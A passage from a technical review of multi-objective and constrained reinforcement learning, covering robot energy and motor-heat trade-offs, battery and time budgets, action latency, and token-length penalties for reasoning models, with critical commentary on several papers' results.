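
Much of the speed comes from parallel simulation. On the cheetah task, MORLAX ran 23 times as many simulation steps per second as HYPER-MORL and reached the shared score 34 times as fast. AMOR was even faster on this task, the simplest of the three.

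Janwani and colleagues also trained a simulated version of BRUCE, the small humanoid from the ECO study, on six objectives: following the commanded movement, following reference joint positions, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes. AMOR took five days to train on seven objectives, but with a different robot and task.

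Policies that swung their arms walked faster and more efficiently than those that kept them rigid. A designer who had fixed the arms in place for appearance would not have learned how much speed and efficiency the robot lost. The team has not yet tested these policies on the physical robot.

### Does the robot deliver the requested trade-off?

A preference-conditioned policy is useful only if its behaviour matches the weights the operator enters. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this match directly. Its policy, FP2, learns from 1.8 million recorded demonstrations and accepts either numerical weights or a phrase such as "run economically".

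To test unfamiliar preferences, the researchers removed 30% of the data. FP2 then had a higher hypervolume than the best earlier method in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers also scored how closely the direction of each result matched the requested trade-off, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the result's direction is perpendicular to the requested one.

Most scores were above 0.9, but in one setting with the hopping robot, FP2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.56 during a second stage of training meant to improve this match. Hypervolume rose slightly during the same stage. A set can therefore contain better policies while giving the operator less control over which one the robot uses.

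*A distributional view on multi-objective policy optimization* (2020) notes that numerical preferences are hard to state because objectives often have different units and scales. If the delivery robot's operator gives deliveries and energy equal weight, the best policy is Idle when energy is measured in watt-hours but Fast when it is measured in kilowatt-hours. The paper proposes a way to set preferences that does not depend on scale. An operator could also ignore the weights and choose a policy by its measured results.

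### What the benchmarks count as energy

The speed-versus-energy tasks do not measure energy in watt-hours. In the version that Hu and Luo describe, the energy reward at each step is

−Σ*a*² + a bonus for staying upright + a constant

where each action *a* is the torque command for one joint. This is the squared-torque proxy from earlier in another form, with the same blind spots.

The "energy efficiency" score combines saving effort with staying upright, because the robot collects the bonus and the constant only until the episode ends. If it falls and the episode ends early, its score can drop even though it uses no more energy.

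These tasks are still useful for comparing search methods, because every method optimizes the same objectives. But an operator could not use such a front to estimate how long a battery would last. It might not even rank the policies correctly, since in the *PhySA* comparison described earlier, the controller that used more torque drew less power. A front for a real robot would need measured power, or a model fitted to it, as one of its objectives.

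### More objectives, more policies

The number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights must add up to 1 and can change in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Yang and colleagues note that the data needed grows quickly too, since 100 points along each of *n* objectives would require 100ⁿ samples. In their expert demonstrations for the hopping robot, 223 recorded runs lay on the Pareto front with two objectives and 8,945 with three.

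A hypernetwork avoids storing thousands of networks, but it still has to learn the trade-offs between the weights it samples. It also relies on weighted sums, and Janwani and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only convex fronts, so its training would not target a policy like Medium. PGMORL and PA2D-MORL also train with weights, but they store any policy that no other policy beats, so they may keep Medium if training happens to produce it.

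All these methods require the designer to list the objectives in advance. Janwani and colleagues give naturalness as an example of a quality that people care about but find hard to write as a formula.

### Choosing after training

Even with a Pareto front, someone still has to judge whether four more deliveries are worth another 60 Wh. But Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical ones, and that decision analysts therefore normally present the options before asking for preferences.

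This reply is convincing for the delivery robot. An operator with the list of policies can choose Fast for a busy week and Slow when the battery ages, without retraining. The choice is also easier to inspect than a small change in a penalty weight, because the list shows the deliveries and energy use of each policy.

The reply is weaker for a large set. Janwani and colleagues plotted 30,720 policies for BRUCE at a single walking speed, too many to compare one by one. An operator would first have to narrow them down, for example by discarding every policy that breaks a firm requirement, as Hu and Luo suggest doing for safety. Discarding policies this way reintroduces limits, but the operator can now see how much each limit would reduce performance before setting it.

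The operator also sees only simulated results, since the new policies from PGMORL, PA2D-MORL, MO-Playground, MAPEX and FP2 were all tested in simulation. Simulation can overstate energy savings, as it did in Arm and colleagues' study, so an operator should measure a few of the most promising policies on the machine itself before choosing one.

Changing the policy while the robot is moving is harder than changing it between missions. Xu and colleagues found that neighbouring parts of a Pareto front can belong to policy families with different gaits, so a small change in preference may require an abrupt change of gait.

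## Can the trade-off change as a motor heats up or a battery drains?

A fixed penalty or torque limit does not change with a motor's temperature, but a cool motor can take a burst of heavy load that would shut down a hot one. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) estimate that each motor of a Unitree Go2 absorbs 421 joules for every degree it warms. If heat enters a motor 100 watts faster than it leaves, the motor takes about four minutes to go from 25 °C to 85 °C, just below the temperature at which the robot shuts down. A robot that has just started work can use that temperature margin to climb a flight of stairs, but after an hour of walking it may have none left.

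Robots often overheat before their batteries run out. A Go2 walking at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room, with the manufacturer's controller and no load, shut down after about two hours with charge left in its battery. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), a running robot's motors cut out after about 50 metres and it fell. The team added a rule outside the learned policy that lowers the speed limit towards 2 metres per second when the motor electronics pass 120 °C and stops the robot at 127 °C.

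Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it can only slow the robot down. For the robot to learn movements that generate less heat, training has to take heat into account. Designers usually give the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and make the torque penalty depend on them. The trade-off then changes with sensor readings, rather than when an operator enters new weights, as with a preference-conditioned policy.

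### How a motor heats up and cools down

The simplest thermal model combines winding heat, which grows with the square of the torque τ, with cooling in proportion to how much hotter the motor is than its surroundings:

d*T*/d*t* = β · τ² − α · (*T* − *T*ₐ)

The left side is the rate at which the motor temperature *T* changes. *T*ₐ is the temperature of the surroundings, β sets how strongly the torque τ heats the motor, and α sets how quickly the motor cools. Under constant torque, the temperature levels off at *T*ₐ + βτ²/α, where heating equals cooling.

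In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to a walking robot that Disney built to resemble Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*. The robot has a heavy head on a slim neck, with small motors under a costume. For the neck motors, α is 0.038, β is 0.377 and *T*ₐ is 43.9 °C. A constant squared torque of 3.6 would eventually heat a motor to about 80 °C, the highest temperature the team wanted to allow, and one of 10.9 would heat it to about 152 °C.

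### Limiting the rate of heating

A penalty for exceeding 80 °C would teach the policy little, because no single action changes the temperature much. Müller and colleagues instead used a control barrier function, a tool from control theory that turns a limit on a quantity into a limit on how fast it may change:

d*T*/d*t* ≤ *b* · (*T*max − *T*)

Here *T*max is 80 °C and *b* is 0.312. If the condition always holds, the motor can heat up only more slowly as it gets closer to the maximum. The gap can shrink by at most a fixed proportion each second, so a motor that starts below the maximum never crosses it.

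Inserting the thermal model gives the largest squared torque the condition permits:

τ² ≤ (α · (*T* − *T*ₐ) + *b* · (*T*max − *T*)) / β

At 70 °C the motor loses 0.038 × 26.1 = 0.99 degrees per second to its surroundings, and its temperature is allowed to rise by up to 0.312 × 10 = 3.12 degrees per second. Torque can therefore heat the motor by up to 0.99 + 3.12 = 4.11 degrees per second, which corresponds to a squared torque of 4.11/0.377 = 10.9.

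| Motor temperature | Cooling, °C per second | Permitted change, °C per second | Permitted squared torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 0.99 | +3.12 | 10.9 |
| 75 °C | 1.18 | +1.56 | 7.3 |
| 80 °C | 1.37 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 85 °C | 1.56 | −1.56 | 0 |

At 85 °C the motor meets the condition only if it produces no torque. Müller and colleagues chose this value of *b* because a larger one would require faster cooling than any policy could achieve.

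During training, the reward loses 2 points for each degree per second of excess heating. A squared torque of 10.9 incurs no penalty at 70 °C but a penalty of about 5.5 points per step at 80 °C. The penalty for the same torque therefore rises as the motor warms, even though the weight of 2 stays fixed. Because only a penalty enforces the heating limit, a policy can still exceed it if the task reward is high enough.

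### What Olaf did as its neck warmed

In the main test, the robot looked upwards while slowly turning its head from side to side. A policy trained without the thermal reward heated the neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the motor. When the policy was trained with the thermal reward, the motor warmed much more slowly and the head followed the intended movement almost as accurately.

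Close to 80 °C, the policy tracked the movement more loosely and moved the head towards level. This took extra torque at first but less afterwards. The team then repeated the movement for an hour. Over the last minute, the motor averaged 77.3 °C and the joints were off by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees.

To give the policy less to learn, Müller and colleagues replaced every motor temperature below 70 °C with 70 °C, both in the policy's inputs and in the thermal reward. The policy therefore could not distinguish a motor at 45 °C from one at 70 °C, so it could adapt to a hot motor but not take full advantage of a cold one.

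### Heat in a four-legged robot

The motors in a four-legged robot sit close together and warm one another. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore modeled heat flow between a Unitree A1's twelve motors, its computer and the air. Their policy observed all twelve motor temperatures, and its reward included a barrier penalty based on a maximum temperature of 60 °C. Training episodes lasted only 20 seconds, too short for a cool motor to overheat, so the team started many episodes with motors near or above the maximum.

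The real robot then walked on flat ground at 1 metre per second with a 3-kilogram load. Without the thermal reward, the front-left knee motor overheated in about 7 minutes. With it, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The motors started the two runs at different temperatures, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference in duration.

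In simulation, the thermal policy held the body higher, so the same joint torque pushed harder against the ground. Arm and colleagues' robot saved power in much the same way. But Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their policy also tended to walk cautiously when its motors were cool, which limited it on steep slopes and stairs.

### Is a single network too cautious?

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance with Residual Policy* that this caution comes from using one network. In their view, a single network cannot learn both agile and heat-saving walking because the two need such different actions.

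The team therefore used two policies. They trained the first to cross rough terrain with no thermal reward, then froze it. The second, called a residual policy, takes the motor temperatures as input and adds a correction to the first policy's commands. Its reward penalises the heating of hot motors and the size of its corrections, so it should change the commands little while the motors are cool.

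The team compared three controllers on a real A1 carrying 3 kilograms along a 650-metre route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The first policy alone overheated a knee motor in about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. With the residual policy, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes and its motors stayed below 50 °C. With a single thermal policy, trained with temperature inputs and the same heating penalty, the motors also warmed slowly, but the robot fell going down stairs.

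In simulation, the single policy responded slowly to changes in commanded speed even at 30 °C, while the residual version responded almost as fast as the first policy alone. This supports the claim that the single policy was too cautious when the motor was cool. Qian and colleagues' admission about their own single policy also supports it.

The evidence does not show that a single network must always behave this way. Wan and colleagues' single policy first learned to cross rough terrain, but its thermal training took place on nearly flat ground, where it may have lost the ability to climb. The residual policy trained on stairs and slopes throughout. When the team tried thermal training on rough terrain with the single policy, the robot ended up standing still. That test is more relevant, but robots also stand still when a penalty is too large, and the team reports only one penalty weight.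 The single policy also lacked the residual policy's penalty for departing from the robot's original way of walking.

According to the paper's text, the heating penalty is almost zero for cool motors, but the printed formula applies it equally at every temperature below 60 °C. The formula is probably a misprint, since the residual policy made only small corrections at low temperatures. If training did use the printed formula, the penalty would encourage caution even in a cool robot.

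The residual policy also sacrificed much of its main task when the motors were hot. In simulated trials on stairs and slopes with motors starting at 58 °C, it reduced the share of runs that overheated from about 70% to below 10%, but the robot drifted off course in about 70% of the stair trials and 45% of the slope trials. Wan and colleagues interpret this drift as the robot turning away from the climb to slow the heating.

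### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues trained a policy that never observes temperature. They calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees once its temperature settles. A penalty on the rate of heating responds faster, but it partly reflects the starting temperature, because the same gait heats a cold motor quickly and a hot one hardly at all.

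Their reward instead penalises the temperatures the motors would reach if the robot kept walking as it is now.

1. The software averages each joint's squared torque and speed over about one second.
2. It puts these averages into a thermal model of the twelve motors and the body, and sets every rate of temperature change to zero. This leaves 13 linear equations, whose solution gives the final temperatures.
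3. It combines the twelve motor temperatures into a smooth approximation of their maximum, which becomes the penalty.

The maximum across motors matters because a single hot motor can stop the robot. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026), the hip motors reached 85 °C with the manufacturer's controller. A learned policy spread the load more evenly, and the motors settled between 42 °C and 62 °C even though the total load increased. A penalty on total load would therefore have favoured the manufacturer's controller, despite its overheating.

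On a Go2 carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second, Ségas and colleagues' policy ran for 174 minutes and emptied the battery, while their baseline overheated after 19 minutes. On a factory circuit with steep stairs and no load, their policy ran for 193 minutes and the baseline for 111. A single network can therefore climb stairs and use a gait that keeps the motors cool. However, the policy always gives up some speed accuracy to do this, even when the motors are already cold. In simulation, its speed errors on stairs were 18% to 19% larger than the baseline's, or about 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second.

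The thermal model alone cannot explain the whole improvement over the baseline. In simulation with the 5-kilogram load, the baseline's hottest motor would have settled at 131 °C, compared with 72 °C for the thermal policy. Another policy used an ordinary penalty on squared torque, set as high as possible while still letting the robot learn to walk on all the terrains. Its hottest motor would have settled at 80 °C, so the simple penalty achieved most of the reduction. The team did not report a test of that policy on the real robot.

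A fixed trade-off can work well for hours of steady walking if it targets the right quantity. Adjusting it to the motor's current temperature should matter more for work in bursts, such as climbing stairs between rests, but none of these teams compared the two approaches on such a task.

### When a low battery weakens the motors

As a battery drains, its voltage falls and the motors can produce less force. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) included the battery voltage, smoothed over 10 seconds, in the inputs to a 38-gram drone's policy. On a fast circular path, this policy had an average error of 7.23 centimetres, compared with 8.53 for a policy with the same thrust range but no voltage reading. It also finished a 20-lap race in 95.24 seconds, compared with 99.76.

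In simulation, the team tested whether the policy used the voltage reading by feeding it voltages recorded at a different charge level. The drone flew circles much less accurately when a full battery was reported as low, but wrong readings had little effect on lap times. Another racing drone, in *SkyDreamer* (2025), estimates its own maximum rotor speed, which falls if the battery discharges too far. Both systems adapt to the remaining thrust, but neither adjusts its flight to make the charge last longer.

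### Carrying the budget in the state

To ration its charge, a robot has to know how much is left. Suppose the delivery robot starts with 70 Wh and needs 10 Wh to get home. Each delivery takes 8 Wh on a quiet day and 12 Wh on a busy one, and the robot cannot otherwise tell the days apart. Without a charge reading, it must always stop after five deliveries to be sure of getting back, but with one it can make seven on quiet days.

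Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a general method. (The name is short for "safety augmented".) They add the remaining budget *z* to the policy's observations. It starts at the limit *d*, and each step subtracts that step's cost *c*:

*z*₀ = *d*, *z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *c*ₜ

While *z* is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once *z* is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. Costs are never negative, so once *z* falls below zero it stays there, and an episode stays within its limit if and only if *z* is never negative.

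If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected score would stay within the limit in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. This rules out the coin toss between Slow and Fast, which stays within a 70 Wh limit only on average. Sootla and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the best policy for any finite penalty needs only the current state and *z*, so ordinary algorithms can train it. But a finite penalty only approximates the guarantee, and a very large one can make training numerically unstable.

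In a task with a double pendulum, a Lagrangian method and CPO kept the cost within its limit on average, but some episodes went far over. Policies trained with Sauté RL stayed within the limit much more reliably and had the best overall results. When the team kept the penalty but hid *z*, the policy left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task, like the delivery robot without a charge reading. Hiding *z* made little difference in a simpler task where every episode started from nearly the same position, because the remaining budget was similar at the same point of each episode.

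A policy trained with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 also worked when the team set the budget to 40 or 80, so an operator could change the limit without retraining. In Safety Gym, however, a few episodes still broke the limit, and average task performance was lower than with the Lagrangian method. The agent can also exceed the budget during training. To reduce this, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also tracks the remaining budget and uses it to narrow the choice of actions.

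Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, tested whether telling a robot its remaining budget improves its performance. Their simulated robot searches a building for objects such as chairs within a limited number of steps, which could stand for energy. The team trained it twice to imitate the same expert demonstrations, once with a sentence in its instructions giving the number of steps left and once without. With 150 steps, the robot found 31.6% of the objects with this countdown and 28.5% without it, a small difference given margins of error of 6 to 7 points. With 2,000 steps, it found 72.7% with the countdown and 63.5% without it. The language-model agent in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also reads its remaining budget as text.

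Earlier work on drones that photograph an area applied the idea to batteries. In *UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues trained a policy to balance coverage against a power budget that varied between missions. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) added charging stops, which let the agent recover the energy it has used, much as a motor can cool down. The current charge reading is enough to ration energy, but battery ageing also depends on earlier charge levels.

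### When a joint has already weakened

Temperature and voltage are easy to measure, but few robots can measure how much strength a worn joint has left. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* estimates this remaining strength from movement. A network takes the last ten commands and the matching observations, then gives each joint a score between 0 (no response) and 1 (full strength). If a knee barely moves when commanded, its score should be low. During training, the network learns to predict the factor by which the simulator has scaled down each joint's commands. The policy receives the predicted scores along with its usual observations.

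The table shows average results with weakened joints on four simulated tasks. Cassie is a two-legged robot and Panda is a robot arm. The first three rows give the return and the last gives the success rate.

| Task | Standard training | Trained with weak joints, no scores | Trained with weak joints and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
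| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with weak joints helped much less on its own than when the policy also received a score for each joint. Replacing the separate scores with one score for the whole robot reduced performance to 82% of the full method's, so it helps to know which joint is weak. But the policy without scores also lacked the ten-step history used to calculate them. Some of the improvement may come from that history, and testing a policy with the history but no scores would show how much.

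All the results come from simulation, and most tests kept each joint's strength constant throughout an episode. None of the tests covered joints that lock or respond late. The method does not penalize further wear, so a policy could maintain its current performance by shifting load onto healthy joints and wearing them out sooner.

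## How are time limits and computing budgets handled?

Time can matter to a robot's operator in several ways. Mission time is how long the whole job takes, and a shorter mission is usually a little better. A deadline is the time after which a result loses most or all of its value, such as a parcel that arrives after the office has closed. Response latency is the delay between an observation and the action based on it. A robot with high latency may hit someone who steps into its path, even if it finishes every mission early.

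Designers can build mission time and deadlines into the training objective. Latency is harder to include because it changes what the robot can control.

### Three ways to encode time

The designer can subtract a small amount from the reward at every step, discount later rewards, or end the episode at a time limit. The table shows what a delivery worth 1 point contributes under each method.

| Delivery at step | Cost of 0.005 per step | Discount factor of 0.99 | Cut-off after 150 steps |
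|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 300 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |

A penalty per step penalizes mission time at a fixed rate, which someone has to choose. In this example, a delivery that takes more than 200 steps is not worth starting if waiting at the depot carries no penalty. If waiting also loses points, a robot that cannot finish may score better by ending the episode early, for instance by falling over.

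With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps of delay remove 0.63 points and the next 100 remove only 0.23. The effect depends on how often the robot acts. A hundred steps last 100 seconds at one decision per second, but only 2 seconds at 50 decisions per second. A designer who doubles the decision rate has to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.995 to keep the same discounting per second. Discounting also shrinks future penalties, so the agent has a reason to postpone them.

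A cut-off is the closest match to a real deadline because every delivery before it counts the same, whether at step 1 or step 149. But it works properly only if the agent receives the time left as an input.

### Why the agent needs a clock

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small problem to show that an agent can need to know how much time remains. The agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 point. After the jump it loses 1 point at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait nine times and then jump. If the agent doesn't know how much time remains, the first step looks the same as the last, so its best plan is never to jump.

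A missing clock also distorts what the agent learns about its surroundings. In another task, an agent on a grid has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 points, and each move costs 1 point. A cell next to the goal is worth 49. From other cells, the agent finds that a move ends the episode one time in three, apparently at random. Its estimate for a cell two moves away is therefore

−1 + 2/3 × 0.99 × 49 = 31.

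The same calculation gives 20 for three moves and 12 for four, although an agent cannot make four moves in three steps. The agent without a clock learned to set off towards goals it could not reach, while the agent with a clock stayed where it was.

A clock also lets the agent take more risk as a deadline approaches. Pardo and colleagues simulated a car stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting in the queue moves the car forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. A driver who always overtakes reaches the exit on at most about 35% of trips, so waiting is better when there is plenty of time. With one place and one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. The agent with a clock learned to switch from waiting to overtaking as time ran out. This is the best policy for the objective, but an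 operator who cares about crashes has to include them in the reward or set a limit on them.

The researchers also gave PPO the remaining time as an input on 19 standard control tasks, which improved its performance and stability. Without this input, training often diverged when they stopped discounting future rewards.

Many time limits exist only to make training convenient, and in those cases an agent that can see how much time is left may learn the wrong behaviour. A simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward at the end of each episode to gain distance, which would be a bad habit for a robot that has to keep going. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues don't show the agent the remaining time. When time runs out, they add the critic's prediction of future reward, as if the episode had continued. A hopper trained this way on episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million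 steps.

### When the action arrives late

These examples assume the agent acts as soon as it observes. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds to compute an action, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Many therefore produce a chunk, a sequence of future actions, in each pass through the network.

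The robot can stop while it computes the next chunk of actions, or carry on with the old one. Computing a chunk takes 80 milliseconds in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), so a robot that stops is idle for that long each time. If it carries on, its first few actions after each observation were planned before that observation. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calculates the number of these actions as the latency divided by the time between commands, rounded down. With a command every 20 milliseconds, a latency of 80 milliseconds means four outdated actions.

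What the robot does next then depends on the queued actions as well as the latest observation. As with the clock, one remedy is to give the policy the missing information. *VLASH* (2025) adds the queued movements to the robot's measured position, so the policy plans from where the robot will be. If a gripper is at 10 centimetres and the queue will move it by 2 and then 3, the policy plans from 15. This corrects the robot's own position but does not predict where a person or a rolling object will be.

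*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) tested the effect of delay on real robots in 480 episodes across six tasks. The delay started at about 6 control steps, and adding 100 or 200 milliseconds raised it to about 11 or 16. Two versions of temporal ensembling, a method that averages overlapping plans, could not run with either addition because they made the robot oscillate so strongly that its protective stop triggered. A penalty for slow missions would not have prevented this, since the robot was reacting to outdated information.

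### Paying for every token

A robot policy of this kind takes about as long to compute one movement as another. A language model has more control over its delay because it can write more or less. Each token it produces, which is a word or part of a word, takes time and computing power. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a reward for correct answers alone does not penalize that length.

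In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) call response time the essential goal in real applications. But response time depends on hardware, software and model size, so most studies instead report token counts as a proxy, much as torque is a proxy for battery drain.

Most of these studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the software compares each answer's reward *r* with the others:

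advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The table shows a group of four answers, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and an optional penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens.

| Answer | Advantage without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 1.18 |
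| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.1 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −1 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

The penalty works as intended here. But suppose all four answers are wrong, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000. Their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of 1 and −1, however small the penalty weight is. Training therefore pushes the model at full strength towards shorter wrong answers on questions it can't solve.

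*LEAD* (2026) traces faults in length training to this practice of adding the rewards together before normalising them. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the worst outcome, reward collapse, in which the length of the answers and their accuracy suddenly fall together. (A later section covers Constrained GRPO, a variant with limits.)

### An average budget

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget *B* for the average number of tokens per answer and enforce it with a multiplier, as in PPO-Lagrangian. The cost of an answer with *L* tokens is

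max(0, (*L* − *B*)/*B*)

so with a budget of 2,000, an answer of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5 and every answer within the budget has a cost of zero. The method also caps the multiplier, so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one.

The standard Lagrangian cost, (*L* − *B*)/*B*, has no floor at zero, so it keeps rewarding answers for getting shorter. When the researchers trained a small mathematics model with it, average length fell below 10 tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and ended with nearly the same length and accuracy as one trained with LACONIC.

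With the floor at zero, an answer already within the budget gains nothing from being shorter. This is a drawback because an average budget should let the model save tokens on easy questions and spend them on hard ones. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of accuracy is at most *B* divided by the maximum answer length. In their main experiment that is 2,000/4,000, or 50 percentage points, so the bound gives little information about the actual loss.

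They tested the method mainly on DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics questions. They also ran it with fixed weights instead of a changing multiplier.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length cost | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed weight 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
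| Fixed weight 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, LACONIC scored 5.5 points higher than the fixed weight that gave answers of similar length. But the comparison tried only three fixed weights, with none between 0.01 and 0.05. Some of the saving also came from cutting off every answer at about 4,000 tokens during training, since GRPO with that cut-off alone shortened the answers by a third.

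Average token use exceeded the budgets on the test questions. It was 2,462 tokens with a budget of 2,000, and 1,643 with a budget of 1,000. Training controls the average on the training questions, and a harder set takes more tokens.

On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, a budget of 1,000 reduced length by 46% compared with GRPO, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.2%.

### An adaptive penalty

*LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), is very similar. Its multiplier also follows the average length, and its penalty also applies only above a target. The main difference is that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the software then clips every score to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer scores −1 at any length, so the model cannot raise its score by making a wrong answer shorter.

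Li and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed weights on four sets of competition mathematics problems, using two models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Model and target | Original | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
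| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The adaptive weight did better in the first two rows, but a fixed weight of 0.2 matched it almost exactly in the third. The theory of fixed penalties predicts such a match when the fixed weight happens to be a good one. The smaller model's score did not drop when its answers shrank by 63%, while the larger model lost more than 5 points when its answers shrank by 38%, probably because the smaller model's answers contained more unnecessary text.

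### A shared budget

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the model three problems at once and 5,120 tokens for all of them. The reward depends on the share of correct answers and their format, not on length. But if the model uses too many tokens on the first problem, it may run out before it finishes the third.

The team then tested the models on one problem at a time, with a generous budget. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics questions.

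| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 64.4% | 64.0% | 5,945 | 2,628 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.8% | 86.9% | 10,802 | 8,479 |

The models remained brief when given single problems, with responses 56% and 22% shorter. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on one competition set and from 91.4% to 87.6% on another set, although Yang and colleagues say that accuracy held steady or improved throughout. The larger model's biggest gain was 13.3 points on the same competition set, which has only 30 questions, so the gain represents four more correct answers.

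An operator can also save more tokens by giving the trained model several problems at once. On one problem set, going from one problem to five at a time cut the smaller model's tokens per problem from 2,637 to 1,013 and its accuracy from 87.5% to 50.0%. Before this training, the same model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 22.5%.

### Does a fixed penalty always stop reasoning too soon?

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Tokens Matter* that a penalty on every token makes a model stop before its accuracy levels off. They assume that accuracy *A* rises with length *L* until it levels off at *L*\*. With a penalty of *w* per token, the model maximises *A*(*L*) − *wL*, so the best length is where one more token adds exactly *w* to accuracy. At *L*\* another token adds nothing, so for any positive *w* the best length is shorter than *L*\*.

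The calculation is correct, but a budget that saves tokens lowers accuracy in the same way. Suppose that accuracy in percentage points is 80 − 5(4 − *L*)², with *L* in thousands of tokens, and stays at 80 beyond 4,000 tokens. Below 4,000, accuracy rises at a rate of 10(4 − *L*) points per thousand tokens. A penalty of 10 points per thousand tokens gives a length of 3,000 tokens and an accuracy of 75%. A budget of 3,000 tokens gives the same length and accuracy, and its multiplier settles at 10 points per thousand tokens. A budget of 4,000 or more avoids the loss, but it has no effect on length in this model, and its multiplier is zero.

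The paper's remedy rewards longer reasoning early in training and introduces a growing penalty once accuracy stops improving. By the paper's equations, the final length is still the point where the accuracy gained from one more token equals the added penalty. The proof that this schedule does at least as well as a fixed penalty compares the two using the schedule's final penalty weight, for which the schedule's length is the best possible by definition. A fixed penalty with that same weight would produce the same length.

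One argument for penalizing long attempts only late in training is that a model may need them to discover how to solve a problem, and an early penalty could prevent that. Other designers added energy penalties late in robot training for the same reason.

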